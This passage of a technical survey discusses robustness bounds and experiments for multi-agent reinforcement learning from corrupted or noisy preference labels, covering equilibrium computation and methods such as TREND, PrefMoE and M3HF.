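The bounds have the following corruption terms, up to constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, n the number of agents, d the number of features and T₁ the number of search steps. The constant ξ measures uniform coverage and the constant C measures unilateral coverage, with subscript R for rewards and P for transitions.

| Goal and coverage | Corruption term in the bound |
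|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, uniform | Hn(1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P) ε^(1−o(1)) |
| Nash equilibrium, unilateral | H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) (1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) √ε |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, unilateral | The same as for the Nash equilibrium |

The o(1) term in the first exponent vanishes as ε approaches zero, so this bound is nearly proportional to ε. All three results assume a linear Markov game and labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model before the attack. The first also requires ξ_R to be at least 5ε, and the uniform condition needs the correction described in the previous section.

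Under the square-root rate, quadrupling ε doubles the corruption term. For example, if ε rises from 1% to 4%, √ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Each bound also has a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, but the corruption term remains however much data the algorithm receives. Nobody knows whether the square root is unavoidable under unilateral coverage. The best known bounds for single agents and two-player zero-sum games have the same rate.

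The first bound is much weaker than it looks in the table. In the full theorem, the reward part also contains a factor of exp(H), which Nika and colleagues leave out of their summary. With 10 steps, this factor is about 22,000. Even if only one record in 10,000 is corrupt, exp(H) × ε is already 2.2 before multiplying by H, n and 1/ξ_R. For the 23-step StarCraft battle in the sample prompt for GPT-4o, the factor is about 10 billion.

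The exponential appears because total rewards can differ a lot over a long trajectory. Differences of 9 and 12 give preference probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999994, so changing a few labels can make it hard to tell which difference is correct. The appendix's constant for this sensitivity also grows exponentially with H, so the square-root bounds may hide a similar factor.

### Coarse correlated equilibria

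The algorithms for the first two bounds compare every joint policy, which is impractical. The algorithm for the third only looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the shared signal's recommendations.

Suppose each robot in the corridor game loses 5 if both push, with the other rewards unchanged, and a fair coin decides which robot pushes and which gives way. Each robot then earns 2.5 on average. A robot that always pushed would earn 5 half the time and lose 5 the other half, averaging 0. One that always gave way would average 1.5. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the robots randomised independently, they could not share the pushing equally without sometimes colliding.

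Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is false. A coarse correlated equilibrium can even include recommendations that an agent would rather reject after seeing them. The agents also need access to the shared signal when they act, which is a problem if they can use only their own observations.

To compute the equilibrium, the algorithm works backwards through the steps and has the agents repeatedly play a small game at each one. It uses Optimistic Hedge, a learning rule that gives more weight to actions that have done well, and returns the average of the joint play. After T₂ rounds, this approach adds an error of about Hn²/T₂.

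The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size but more slowly than an exponential. One term is (nd)^log(1/ε). If n × d is 100 and the logarithm is natural, this term is about 1.6 billion for ε = 1% and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.01%. The method avoids searching all joint policies, but it may still be far too slow in practice.

Nika and colleagues report no experiments and list them as future work.

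### Experiments with wrong labels

No published experiment appears to have flipped a controlled share of the preference labels for a team of learning agents. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler lowered O-MAPL's win rate, but Bui and colleagues did not measure either model's error rate. The closest controlled evidence comes from single-agent experiments.

In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with labels from a script, flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of them. Their method trains three reward models at once. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss and passes them to the next model for training. This resembles trimmed maximum likelihood, except that each model's data is selected by another model, so it is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. The method also uses one to three expert demonstrations.

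With 40% of labels flipped, an ordinary two-phase baseline failed completely at pressing a button. The three reward models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. Much of the robustness therefore comes from information outside the labels. On a hammering task with the same flip rate, selection raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. For every 100 pairs, it kept about 48 of the 60 correct labels and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The remaining errors are no longer random, because the wrong labels that pass selection tend to agree with the reward models' predictions.

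Huang and colleagues also used Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model, to label images of the robot. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. With these labels, a standard method succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% when a demonstration was added, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong, and both methods performed poorly. Labels with 50% random errors contain no information, so no selection rule could recover the correct order from them.

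In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish random label flips from disagreement between people. They trained reward models on labels from 100 crowd workers and added further flips. The table shows average scores on six simulated walking and running tasks.

| Reward model | No added flips | 30% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer (PrefMMT) | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| Transformer with four weighted sub-models (PrefMoE) | 84.3 | about 74 |
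| Ensemble that filters suspicious labels (RIME-offline) | 67.3 | 59.8 |

The filtering ensemble lost the least, but it uses simpler networks that score each step separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of pairs fixed. More annotators hurt the single transformer most and barely affected PrefMoE, whose sub-models can represent different criteria. Representing different criteria could be useful for teams if one labeller values survival and another values a quick victory.

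Filtering treats such disagreement as error. Yuan and colleagues argue that it discards useful pairs when labels are mostly consistent, but their results offer little support for this. On five robot-arm tasks, the filtering ensemble averaged 62.5% success, and a similar model without filtering averaged 62.7%.

### Checking advice against a known reward

*M3HF* handles unreliable feedback for a team by testing whether the feedback helps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the method to train three cooking agents in a version of the game Overcooked. A person watches the agents up to five times during training and describes what they should change. A language model turns these comments into extra rewards for individual agents, such as a reward for moving towards an onion.

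After each round, the algorithm checks whether the agents performed better on the game's original reward than in the previous round. If they did, the newest learned reward gets more weight, and otherwise it gets less. Older learned rewards also lose weight over time. In one kitchen, the average return was 68.7 without these adjustments and 102.7 with them.

This method can recognise bad advice by checking it against a trusted reward, which is unavailable when learning from preference labels alone. The check is also slow because each round lasts 5,000 episodes. When Wang and colleagues used low-quality feedback that wrongly described the agents as successful with nothing to improve, performance was only slightly below that of the underlying algorithm. This was a much easier test than misleading advice because the feedback contained no harmful instructions.

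### Does noise hurt one-phase or two-phase methods more?

Flips also shrink the rewards implied by O-MAPL and MADPO, which have no separate reward model but use the same Bradley-Terry formula as two-phase methods. The effect on the policy depends more on the penalty for departing from known behaviour than on whether there is a reward model. Suppose two actions are equally common in the recordings, their rewards differ by 2.20, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5. The best policy chooses the better action 99% of the time. If flips reduce the fitted difference to 1.05, this falls to 89%. A two-phase method with the same penalty would show the same drop. Without a penalty, it would still choose the better action every time, unless errors reversed the order, in which case it would always choose the worse one.

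With limited data, a reward model may help by averaging over many labels. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes this argument when discussing SPO, a method implemented without a learned preference or reward model. After tests with randomly flipped labels, the paper concludes that learning such a model can help considerably in some noisy settings but has little value when labels are always right. This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to O-MAPL, because its value networks also average over labels. A one-phase method could also filter out labels with high losses, as TREND does.

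The StarCraft results don't show whether label errors hurt SL-MARL more than O-MAPL. SL-MARL gained more when GPT-4o's labels replaced tier labels, possibly because errors in the tier labels had hurt it more. But behaviour cloning, which learns no rewards, also gained more than O-MAPL. The comparison between MARLHF and MADPO used only error-free labels, so it doesn't show how errors affect either method.

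A fair test would train a one-phase and a two-phase method on O-MAPL's StarCraft data with the same labels flipped, at several flip rates, using the same mixing network and policy extraction method for both. It should also include errors concentrated on one unit's role, since a method that averages out random flips could still learn the wrong reward for that unit.
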